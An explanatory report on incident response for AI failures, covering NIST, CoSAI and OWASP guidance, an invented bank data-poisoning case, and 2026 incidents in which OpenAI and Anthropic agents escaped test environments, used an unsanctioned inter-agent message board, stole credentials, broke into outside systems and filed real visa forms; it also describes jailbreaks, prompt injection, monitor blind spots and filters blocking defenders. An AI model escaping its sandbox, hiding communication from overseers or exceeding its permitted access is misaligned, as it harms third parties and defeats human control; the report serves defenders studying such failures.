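# Incident response for catastrophic and frontier AI failures

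## What is incident response, and what counts as a catastrophic AI failure?

Incident response is the set of prepared steps an organisation uses to detect, contain, investigate and recover from a failure. The practice developed in cybersecurity, where the failure is usually a break-in, and AI companies adopted it. They first used it for problems that resemble ordinary computer problems: people misusing a chatbot, tampered training data, and service outages. The most capable AI systems can also fail in less familiar ways. In July 2026, an AI system being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of its test environment and broke into another company's computers without an attacker directing it.

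It is unsettled whether the inherited practices are good enough for failures of that sort, and for much worse ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a standard guide to incident response, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) asked the workshop's participants whether the existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from those it was meant for.

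### The incident response lifecycle

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm types a password into a fake login page, and an intruder uses the account to send customers invoices with a new bank account number. The firm already logs every login and has a written list of people to call (preparation). A customer phones about a strange invoice, and the IT manager finds a login from another country in the records (detection and analysis). The manager immediately locks the account to stop more invoices from going out (containment). Containment comes early because it limits the damage before anyone understands its full extent. The manager then looks for anything the intruder left behind, such as a rule that forwards all mail to an outside address, and deletes it (eradication). The bookkeeper gets a new password and goes back to work (recovery). A week later, the firm decides that nobody can change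 bank details without a phone call.

The 2012 edition of NIST's guide, SP 800-61, arranged the work this way, as a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which includes the phone-call rule. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced that edition in April 2025 with revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, because the circle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could finish with one in a day or two. Incidents now come often, and recovery can take weeks or months, so they reorganised the guide around the six functions of NIST's general framework for cybersecurity.

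| Function | What it covers | Place in the older model |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Setting the organisation's risk strategy and policy, and checking on them | Preparation |
| Identify | Understanding current risks, and collecting lessons for improvement | Preparation; the improvement part also replaces post-incident activity |
| Protect | Using safeguards against those risks | Preparation |
| Detect | Finding and analysing possible attacks | Detection and analysis |
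| Respond | Acting on an incident once somebody has found it | Containment, eradication and recovery |
| Recover | Restoring what the incident damaged | Containment, eradication and recovery |

Only detect, respond and recover are incident response in the strict sense, while govern, identify and protect go on all the time and serve many purposes. The largest practical change is that staff should often share lessons as soon as they have them. For example, the bookkeeper's firm would introduce its phone-call rule that same afternoon.

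Nelson and colleagues also recommend that an organisation decide in advance which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and they note that top management may reserve that decision for itself when critical services are involved. They advise writing procedures for the most common kinds of incident, since nobody can write one for every situation, and for a few processes that would become urgent in an emergency.

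The guide covers only cybersecurity events, and what it leaves out matters more for AI. A flood or a power cut can be an "adverse event" in the guide's terms but is outside its scope. Every example of an incident that Nelson and colleagues list involves an attacker: ransomware, stolen administrator passwords, a vendor's software altered on its way to customers. A model that goes badly wrong with nobody attacking it has no obvious place in the guide. NIST has more or less conceded this in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on the findings of the May workshop, which names an update of SP 800-61 among the areas for future work.

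### Frontier models and the companies around them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the threshold rises as models improve. Under a voluntary scheme that President Donald Trump set up in June 2026, US agencies are to develop a confidential benchmark that the National Security Agency (NSA) will use to decide which new models qualify as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

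A model's weights are the numbers set by its training. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

An agent is a model with tools that let it take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. For example, a chatbot can answer a question about a bug in a program, while an agent can also edit the code, run the tests and install the result. Software around the model connects it to its tools, and a large agent system may contain several smaller agents working on parts of the job.

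Three kinds of company are involved in building and running a model, and each can stop different things. The developer trains the model and can alter or withdraw it. The deployer uses it in a product or service, such as a bank's customer helpline, and can disconnect it there. The compute provider owns the data centres where the model trains or runs, and can switch off the machines. One company may fill more than one of these roles.

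SP 800-61 already covers cloud companies, the ordinary kind of compute provider. Nelson and colleagues describe a responsibility shared between the provider and its customers, with a contract that spells out what the provider may do by itself, such as deactivating a service to contain an incident. A provider sees activity across all its customers and may spot an attack before any one of them does. It also has privileged access to their systems, so a dishonest employee or a break-in at the provider endangers all of them.

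### Four kinds of severe failure

Most AI failures are far from catastrophic. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, lists user error, discrimination and data drift (the world changing so that it no longer matches what a model learned) among unintentional failures. A catastrophic failure causes or threatens mass casualties, very large economic damage or lasting loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Each law that uses the concept sets its own threshold. A failure can reach that scale by at least four routes, each of which can also produce small failures.

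Deliberate misuse is the most familiar kind of failure. Raunak and Cihon give two scenarios: a criminal uses a model to help create a biological weapon, and a state runs offensive cyber operations through several accounts with one AI provider. Both can happen even when the model is working properly. Using several accounts makes the state's operations harder to stop, because blocking the account that responders have noticed leaves the others running.

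Theft or leak of weights is worse in that the developer loses its usual remedies. Raunak and Cihon list model theft among the attacks to plan for. In a severe case, an intruder copies a frontier model's weights, runs them on other hardware and trains away the model's refusals. The copy keeps working even if the developer blocks accounts or closes its own service. Distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers, can have a similar result without any theft of files. Raunak and Cihon include the case of an attacker who does this to get an uncensored version.

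AI failures could disrupt critical services without anyone intending harm. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that failures of future advanced models could spread disruption across essential services and infrastructure. The best illustration of how that might look is a failure of ordinary software. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Windows computers, which disrupted airlines, banks and shops around the world within hours. Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response* draws the parallel with AI. The comparison is fair for how the failure spread, because a single supplier's mistake affected a great many customers. It is weaker for the repair, because CrowdStrike's engineers had a particular faulty file to find and remove, while a model's mistakes may differ from one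 occasion to the next.

The remaining kind is an agent acting outside its limits, which has already happened. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped the test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark, a standard test of hacking skill, and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub where people share AI models and datasets (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Newspapers called the agent "rogue", but Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objected to the word. In his view, the agent did what it was asked to do, but did it by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published in August 2026, covers the alignment of the company's models (whether they pursue what their makers intend) as well as security and monitoring.

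The damage in that case was far from catastrophic, but its cause, an agent getting past the limits of its own test, is a small instance of loss of control. Somani and colleagues define loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

### Control incidents and near misses

The US government now has a name for such events, "SI control incident", which means an AI control incident. On 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in federal agencies' reports, websites and letters. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines SI as whatever an existing statute calls artificial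 intelligence, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. In the industry, "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, issued by NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test agents. It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set to define the task or keep people in charge of it. These limits can be implicit, so an action can count even if the operator never expressly prohibited it. A control incident can happen in development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

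The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from the older idea of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or the information on it is the target. One event can be both. The July break-in was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, whose staff had to keep an intruder out, and a control incident for OpenAI, whose staff had to find out why their own system had broken in. A control incident can also involve no hacking. The agencies mention agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authority.

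Some severe failures fit neither definition. For example, a model could badly misforecast demand on a power grid, and operators relying on the forecast could cause a blackout. Nobody would have attacked anything, and the model would have stayed within its task. Raunak and Cihon had proposed a wider category in May that would cover this case, the "AI-induced incident", in which the development, use (including misuse) or malfunction of an AI system causes harm.

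Woodward's objection depends on what "uninstructed" means. Under the agencies' wording, an action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. OpenAI's staff set the agent a goal but did not direct it to break into Hugging Face, so the event qualifies, whether or not "rogue" is a fair description. "Significant" is vaguer, and the agencies leave the scoring of severity to future work.

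The same wording excludes actions that an attacker causes by prompt injection. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. If a hidden line in an email leads an agent to send out a company's files, the agencies treat the action as instructed because somebody did instruct it, even though the operator never wanted it. They do the same for a model into which somebody has deliberately built a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. This makes sense because responders to an injection have to shut out an adversary and close an entry point, whereas the cause of a control incident lies in the agent, its task or its surroundings, and there may be no adversary.

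The rule is harder to apply in the first hour, because responders who see an agent copying files may not yet know whether anyone told it to, and the label depends on that. NSA (2026), which announced the guidance, described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The joint definition is better to use because the NSA description, read literally, would include the injected agent and leave out an escape that affected nothing beyond the laboratory.

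A near miss is an event that caused no control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose an agent finds a working administrator password left in its test environment, but the test ends before the agent uses it. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the controls have a gap. The older definition of a cybersecurity incident in SP 800-61 includes an occurrence that "imminently jeopardizes" a system. A security team using that definition would count some near misses as incidents, so its counts can't be compared directly with those of a team that tracks control incidents.

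## What do existing AI incident-response frameworks tell an organisation to do?

Two long guides published in 2025 adapt ordinary incident response to AI. The more detailed one is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. Its editors came from companies such as Cisco, IBM and Trend Micro. The other, OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), is for security staff who may know little about AI. OWASP is a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Both guides keep NIST's lifecycle and explain what each phase involves for a model. A shorter document from the US agency CISA, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025), covers sharing information between organisations.

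### Incident types

CoSAI sorts incidents by the part of the system where they happen.

| Part of the system | Kinds of incident | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Poisoned training data, leaks, tampered inputs | Fake reviews in a dataset make a model favour certain products |
| Model | Theft, recovery of private training data, backdoors | A secret phrase makes a model classify harmful content as safe |
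| Deployment | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, agents taking unexpected actions | Text planted where an assistant will read it makes the assistant disclose restricted information |
| Infrastructure | Break-ins, overloading, attacks through software libraries | A flood of requests disrupts a translation service |
| User interaction | Malware and phishing written with AI, exploitation of a model's errors | Criminals use a model to write flawless phishing emails |

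CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) introduced a framework in which nearly every entry involves an attacker. One exception is "rogue agentic AI", meaning an agent that takes unexpected actions. The example is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks", which is very mild given that the paper cites progress towards fully autonomous agents as a reason for needing the framework.

The framework is also inconsistent about its scope. Its executive summary has a second, wider list of incidents that includes bias, deepfakes and declining accuracy, while an appendix puts safety, bias, deepfakes and phishing outside the coalition's remit. All six sample playbooks (written procedures for one kind of incident) deal with attacks, so the narrower scope applies in practice. One of them covers stolen cloud credentials, an attack that doesn't have to involve AI.

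OWASP defines an incident more broadly, as any event where an AI system's behaviour leads to unintended, harmful or riskier outcomes. Its examples include Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer. But OWASP's detailed instructions cover only attacks on AI systems, their supply chains and outside model providers. An airline whose chatbot invents policies would find general advice on preparation and severity, but no procedure for that kind of failure.

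### Roles and severity levels

In CoSAI's sample table of roles, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. AI engineers do the technical work for both. The commander consults lawyers before taking the model offline. Communications staff prepare external statements, and the lawyers are accountable for them.

OWASP adds specialists to the usual security team. An abuse analyst reproduces malicious prompts, a data scientist measures how far the model's behaviour has changed, and a model governance lead decides whether to roll the model back or activate a kill switch. This authority overlaps with the commander's in CoSAI's table, so an organisation using both guides has to decide beforehand which of the two roles makes the decision. A company with fewer than 200 employees might manage with five to seven people, most of them doing this alongside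 other work. For large companies, OWASP recommends a standing agreement with their cloud providers so that they can isolate a model quickly.

CoSAI also divides responsibility between companies. It makes the developer or host responsible for the model's robustness, its built-in safeguards and the machines it runs on. The deployer is responsible for its own prompts and filters, and has to detect incidents in its own product.

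The two guides differ most on severity. CoSAI tells responders to consider how serious an incident is, how far it has spread, which regulations apply and whom it affects, but does not define severity levels. Its sample playbook for poisoned data gives a severity score of 75 and an impact score of 60 without explaining how they were determined.

Under OWASP's severity scale, responders score an incident from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions, including its impact on the system's function and on data, and the highest score becomes the overall score. If the functional impact is 2, the data impact is 4 and everything else is 1, the incident is a 4, or "critical". Averaging the scores would give 1.8 and hide the data problem. For critical incidents, OWASP suggests informing executives immediately, starting containment within 15 minutes, removing the cause within four hours and restoring service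 within eight.

### Evidence

A model's mistakes vary from one occasion to the next, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a fault. CoSAI therefore recommends keeping the model's original output, the user's prompt, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the settings and the model version. The log should also show any documents the model retrieved before answering and, for an agent, every tool it used. Timestamps and session numbers let investigators join these records into one timeline.

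Responders should also copy the weights and any attached databases before they contain the incident, since containment can destroy evidence. Resetting an agent's memory, for example, stops a planted instruction from working and also erases the instruction.

Keeping all these records has drawbacks. OWASP warns that users' prompts may contain confidential material, and CoSAI advises deciding what to retain while designing the system, because storage is limited. Organisations also need to monitor their logs. In the 2019 break-in at the bank Capital One, one of CoSAI's case studies, an attacker took the data of more than 106 million people. The bank had logs of the activity, but nothing raised an alarm, and it learned of the theft from an outsider.

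### A jailbroken or misused service

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A user might ask a chatbot to play a character with no rules and then request working malware. Most attackers need several tries, so the first sign is often a run of blocked requests. One of OWASP's sample rules applies when requests from a single internet address fail more than 50 content checks in ten minutes. Software then suspends the API key, the credential that lets a customer's program reach the model, and alerts whoever is on call. Similar prompts from several accounts are another trigger, since they may point to a coordinated attack. A jailbreak that works on the first try produces no run of blocked requests, so the company also needs a way for users and outside researchers to report jailbreaks.

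The abuse analyst checks what the model produced and whether the prompt works for other users. If it does, the incident commander declares an incident, and engineers restrict the service. They can limit the number of requests, tighten the filters, require human approval for risky tasks or disable an agent's tools.

CoSAI's playbook for prompt injection bases containment on where the hostile text came from. If a user typed it, the software suspends that user's session and a person reviews the history. If it came from a web page, the software filters or removes the page's text and the service keeps running. If somebody put it in an agent's own configuration, the agent goes offline. All three responses end with an alert to the security team and an entry in the incident log. Most customers notice nothing when one session stops, so a company can suspend a session on fairly weak evidence.

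To remove the cause, engineers may rewrite the system prompt, add filters or train the model further. They then repeat the attack, and a red team (testers playing the attacker) tries variations on it. Microsoft points out that a replay is weak proof of a fix because a model's answers vary. If a jailbreak works one time in twenty, a single retest would miss it 95% of the time even with no fix, while 100 independent retests would miss it only about 0.6% of the time. Someone therefore has to decide how rarely the attack must succeed for the system to count as recovered. Recovery also covers only the service, since closing a user's account does not remove malware the user already has.

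### Poisoned data: a bank's fraud model

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training data. The following case is invented, but the steps come from the two guides. A bank uses a model to score card payments for fraud and retrains it on the first of every month, using past payments marked as genuine or fraudulent. In early March, a criminal group starts buying gift cards from one online shop with its own bank cards. It never disputes a payment, so the bank marks them all as genuine. The models trained in April and May learn that this kind of purchase is safe. In mid-May, the group starts making the same purchases with stolen cards, and the model lets them through.

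#### Detection

If the bank handles a million payments a day and 300 fraudulent ones get through, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.03 percentage points. Customers notice first, when they find gift cards on their statements. An analyst looks up the disputed payments and sees that the model scored nearly all of them as very safe.

OWASP's lists of signs of poisoning include errors concentrated on one kind of input, high confidence in wrong answers and a change in behaviour after retraining. To check for a change after retraining, the analyst runs the March and May versions of the model on the same disputed payments. The March version flags most of them, which makes an ordinary new fraud technique a less likely explanation, because the older model should have missed that too.

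CoSAI's poisoning playbook has only two working steps. Software scans the training data for unusual patterns or labels, and then a person reviews the results and judges whether poisoning is likely. The bank has to take the rest of its response from the framework's general tables and from OWASP.

#### Isolation

The incident commander scores the damage to the training data as a 4, so the whole incident is critical and the 15-minute target applies. Switching the model off would be quick, but the bank would then have to stop every card payment or let every one through unchecked. OWASP advises checking what depends on a model before taking it offline. The bank keeps the model running and sends all gift-card purchases from that shop to human reviewers.

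Engineers also cancel the June retraining, which would have trained the model on more bad records. Before changing anything else, they copy the current model and its training data.

The bank then works out how far the damage has spread, which OWASP calls the blast radius. For an AI system, this includes the decisions people or software made based on its output. In this case, those decisions are all the matching payments the bank has approved since 1 April, when the first poisoned model went into use. If the bank also trained a credit-limit model on the same records, that model is suspect too.

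#### Tracing the bad data

Data scientists compare the training sets month by month. They find a cluster of gift-card purchases that begins in March, comes from a few dozen recently opened accounts and has no disputes. Without provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from and when it entered the training set, the bank could see that the model had changed but would struggle to identify which data had changed it.

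For choosing which model version to restore, the date of the earliest bad record matters more than the date of the first stolen payment. The newest clean version is the one from 1 March. The April model had already been trained on the March purchases, although customers saw nothing wrong until May.

#### Rollback

Engineers compare the stored March model's digital signature or checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents) with their records to check that it is the file they originally saved. CoSAI released a companion paper on signing models alongside its framework, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). A signature shows that nobody has altered the file since the bank signed it, but not that the training data was clean, so the tracing comes first.

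The bank puts the March model back into service that evening. That model was not trained on the frauds that appeared in April and May, so the bank adds hand-written rules for those and keeps the reviewers on gift cards. Rollback is probably the only way for the bank to meet OWASP's eight-hour target, since cleaning several months of data and retraining on it would take longer.

#### Retraining and testing

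The data scientists remove the group's records and train a new model on the rest. Deleting every gift-card purchase would remove the poisoned records, but the model would then have no examples of honest gift-card purchases and might block them. A fraud model is small enough to retrain from scratch, but it is much less clear whether retraining removes a fault in a frontier model.

The new model must catch the disputed payments and approve a sample of legitimate gift-card purchases. It must also perform as well as the old one on every other kind of payment, because the group may have tried the same trick elsewhere. A red team then tries to poison a test copy in the same way. For a couple of weeks, the new model scores live payments, but its scores aren't used to approve or block them. Staff compare these scores with the March model's. CoSAI recommends restoring service in stages, with leadership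 approval at key points and closer monitoring throughout.

The bank's service is roughly back to normal when the March model takes over. But the incident is over only when the clean model has passed its tests and the bank has closed the route that let the bad records in, for instance by no longer treating undisputed payments from new accounts as proof of honesty.

#### Notice to customers

The bank refunds the customers whose cards the group used and tells them that its checks failed to stop the payments. It also explains the delay to honest customers whose purchases the reviewers held up. Lawyers approve the wording of these messages and work out whether the bank must notify any regulator about the incident. CoSAI names several American and European notification laws but doesn't give their deadlines, and it tells readers to consult their lawyers. Staff meet within a week or two to review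 what happened without assigning blame, and they give each improvement an owner and a due date.

Other banks may have the same group among their customers, and CISA's playbook can help the bank warn them. It explains what a company can voluntarily tell the agency about an attack on an AI system or a weakness in one, and how the agency can share that information. The bank could describe the pattern of purchases without naming any customer, and another bank could search its own training data for it. The playbook helps little with the earlier steps because it covers cooperation and leaves the repair of the model to its owner.

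### An outage

An outage is the most ordinary of the three cases, and the AI guides cover it least. CoSAI has no playbook for outages, though it lists overloading an AI service among infrastructure incidents and mentions backup systems in its recovery advice. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation from Google's trust and safety team, classes denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to make a service unusable) as cybersecurity incidents that can hit any product, and limits AI incidents to those involving a model's output. By contrast, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) treats downtime of critical AI systems as part of the problem, because businesses increasingly depend on these systems to make decisions.

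OWASP counts runaway use of computing power as an AI incident, even when nobody intended it. A shipping company that uses an outside provider's model to translate customs forms, for example, would start its response when answers slow down or stop, or when the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) suddenly jumps. The cause could be an attack, a fault at the provider or a single badly written request that makes an agent repeat the same steps.

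Engineers at the provider find the source of the load, block or slow it, and kill any process that is out of control. The shipping company can't do any of this, so its incident manager and the head of the customs team decide which forms are urgent and send those to human translators or to another provider's model. They may have to do without some features, and they should check the new model's translations before relying on them, because it makes different mistakes from the old one.

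The provider has recovered when its service runs at normal speed under normal load and whatever overloaded it can't easily do so again. The shipping company also needs to clear its backlog and switch back from the substitute. If the provider changed the model during the repair, the company should test it on some familiar forms before trusting it again. OWASP recommends comparing a model's answers on fixed test inputs over time, which would reveal such a change.

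### What the frameworks assume

The procedures for all three cases rest on some shared assumptions, which the guides mostly leave unstated:

- The organisation controls the system. Its staff can change the model, disconnect its tools and switch it off, or at least cut their connection to a provider's model.
- A sound earlier version exists, and staff can tell which one it is.
- The opponent is outside the AI system. A person or group attacks or misuses the model, and the model does not itself work against the people handling the incident.
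- Responders can trust the logs to give a true and sufficiently complete account of what the system did.
- Harm is bounded and mostly reversible, so that the organisation can find those affected, refund or repair what they lost, and return to normal.

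## What happened when companies had to handle frontier AI incidents in 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped and broke into Hugging Face. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier, and the company has since published enough dates and times to follow its response step by step. In the three months after the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of smaller incidents, several of which the company involved had not noticed for months.

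### The Hugging Face timeline

The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The last column matches each step to a stage of the incident response lifecycle.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Stage of the lifecycle |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Detection, but the leaders of incident response don't learn of it |
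| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to an evaluation and let the evaluation run | Detection and analysis, no containment |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; responders find a compromised internal service and rebuild it | Detection, containment, eradication |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | Recovery |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None at OpenAI, where nobody notices |
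| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | The victim's own response |
| 19 July | Another alert; responders begin stopping the evaluation | Detection, containment |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies connect their investigations | Analysis, notice to the victim |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | Notice to the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining copies of the main model | Containment |
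| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | Lessons |

The 27 June alert came 22 days before the detection on 19 July, and the break-in began 14 days after the alert. The delay was nearly eight weeks if counted from the sightings in late May. OpenAI moved much faster after 19 July, contacting Hugging Face within about a day and publicly naming its own models a day later. The full report took another 36 days.

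### The missed warnings

The message board was a place in an internal software store where agents working on separate tasks left notes for one another. OpenAI had not set it up or approved it. The team that saw it in late May had found a control incident, even though no one outside the company had yet been harmed.

The June alert reached people who could have acted. Responders linked the suspicious activity to the message board and to ExploitGym, the benchmark the agents were taking, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. They may have read the alert about probing as a sign that the test was going to plan, since an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to probe for weaknesses. OWASP's severity scale might not have helped either, because nothing had visibly broken by 27 June.

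The outage a week later was harder to ignore, and the response went well by the standards of ordinary incident response. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July and found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the software store. They took it offline, saved its storage as evidence and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was online about five and a half hours after they opened the incident, within OWASP's eight-hour target for restoring a service. The next day, OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used.

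Within two days of the rebuild, agents were using the new version to reach the internet again. The responders had treated the event as a compromised server, so they had repaired the server and left the agents unchanged. The agents that drove the later break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the message board was up. OpenAI's investigators found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had become more common over the course of one of the training runs behind that model. The rebuild accidentally wiped the message board, but that couldn't undo the change that had occurred during training.

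The leaders handling the July outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although the responders of 27 June had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it a month before that. OpenAI had the information it needed but failed to get it to the people making the decision. OpenAI conceded in its blog post of 26 August that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "could have" in its technical report of the same day. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, wrote more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

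Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that many security experts believe basic cybersecurity controls could have prevented a good number of the year's incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that weak controls and unexpectedly fast progress in the models had both played a part. The events of early July fit Chen's view better. OpenAI had given many agents a shared password to the software store, an ordinary weakness, and removed it on 5 and 6 July, but the agents then got out through flaws that nobody had known about.

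### From the second alert to containment

The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, before dawn on a Sunday in San Francisco. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. That is far longer than OWASP's 15-minute target, though the responders first had to recognise the incident as critical. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July had also come at a weekend. The timing may be chance, but agents keep running when most staff are off work.

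Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating.

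Each company had held part of the evidence. Hugging Face's announcement had been public for four days by then. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data.

Finding every copy of the main model took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, and they had locked away the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after detection, it found and shut down one more version with little traffic, even though it had built the model and owned the records of where it was running.

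### The damage

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that run Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and keys for its databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also reached five customer datasets, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026).

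Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, according to The Record. This probably limited the harm more than anything else, because many organisations download models from the site and an altered one could have spread the damage to them.

The agents also misused an account at another storage service and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on its products, but the 956 stolen secrets included credentials for sensors belonging to its security monitoring tool. There is no evidence that the agents used them to blind the monitoring. An incident team that learns of such a theft still has to ask whether it can trust what the tool shows.

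Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct an intrusion of 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of nearly three a minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The staff tried to use frontier models to analyse the logs, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, evidently because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from somebody planning one.

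Even so, Hugging Face published its technical timeline on 27 July, 30 days before OpenAI's. Two days after that, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts. OpenAI had more to investigate, since it had to explain why its agents had behaved as they did, but it is still odd that the victim was the first to give the public a detailed account.

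### The monitoring that was not running

Many frontier models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, as they work. OpenAI uses other AI models to read this text and flag signs of cheating or sabotage. Before July, these monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but they did not run on the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If the breach began on 11 July, the team would have been paged at least nine days before the alert that finally led to a response.

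The claim is plausible, but the test behind it relied on hindsight, because OpenAI's investigators had improved the monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behaviour they already knew had occurred. A page also helps only if the people who receive it act. The June alert reached the right sort of people in good time, and they let the evaluation run.

In a report of 9 September on break-ins by its models, Anthropic describes running new monitors over the old transcripts. One type, which reads the chain of thought after the event, would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had kept writing that its surroundings were a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

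OpenAI also now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, if responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the evaluation continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. OpenAI is writing down which behaviours require escalation and who may stop a run or approve restarting it.

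The changed process soon had a real test on 20 September, another Sunday, when an agent got out of its test environment during training. According to press reports relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but staff stopped the training by hand only two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. Detection was now fast, at least in this case, but the stop took far longer than the two 30-minute targets combined, assuming that the alert belonged in the most severe class.

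### Incidents found months later

OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day, they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside company that built the tests had left a connection open.

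Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking, but the earliest of these break-ins happened in April, and neither of the two victims it could initially reach had noticed anything. In one incident, a model published malicious software on a public site, where it stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

The first search also missed a case. In August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators, Anthropic found another set of tests with an open connection and, among them, a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic had little choice but to use a model, since one person spending a minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need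 about 77 years of full-time work. The result therefore depends on a Claude model's judgement of what other Claude models did.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a batch of milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in total. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August, which suggests that nobody had caught the first.

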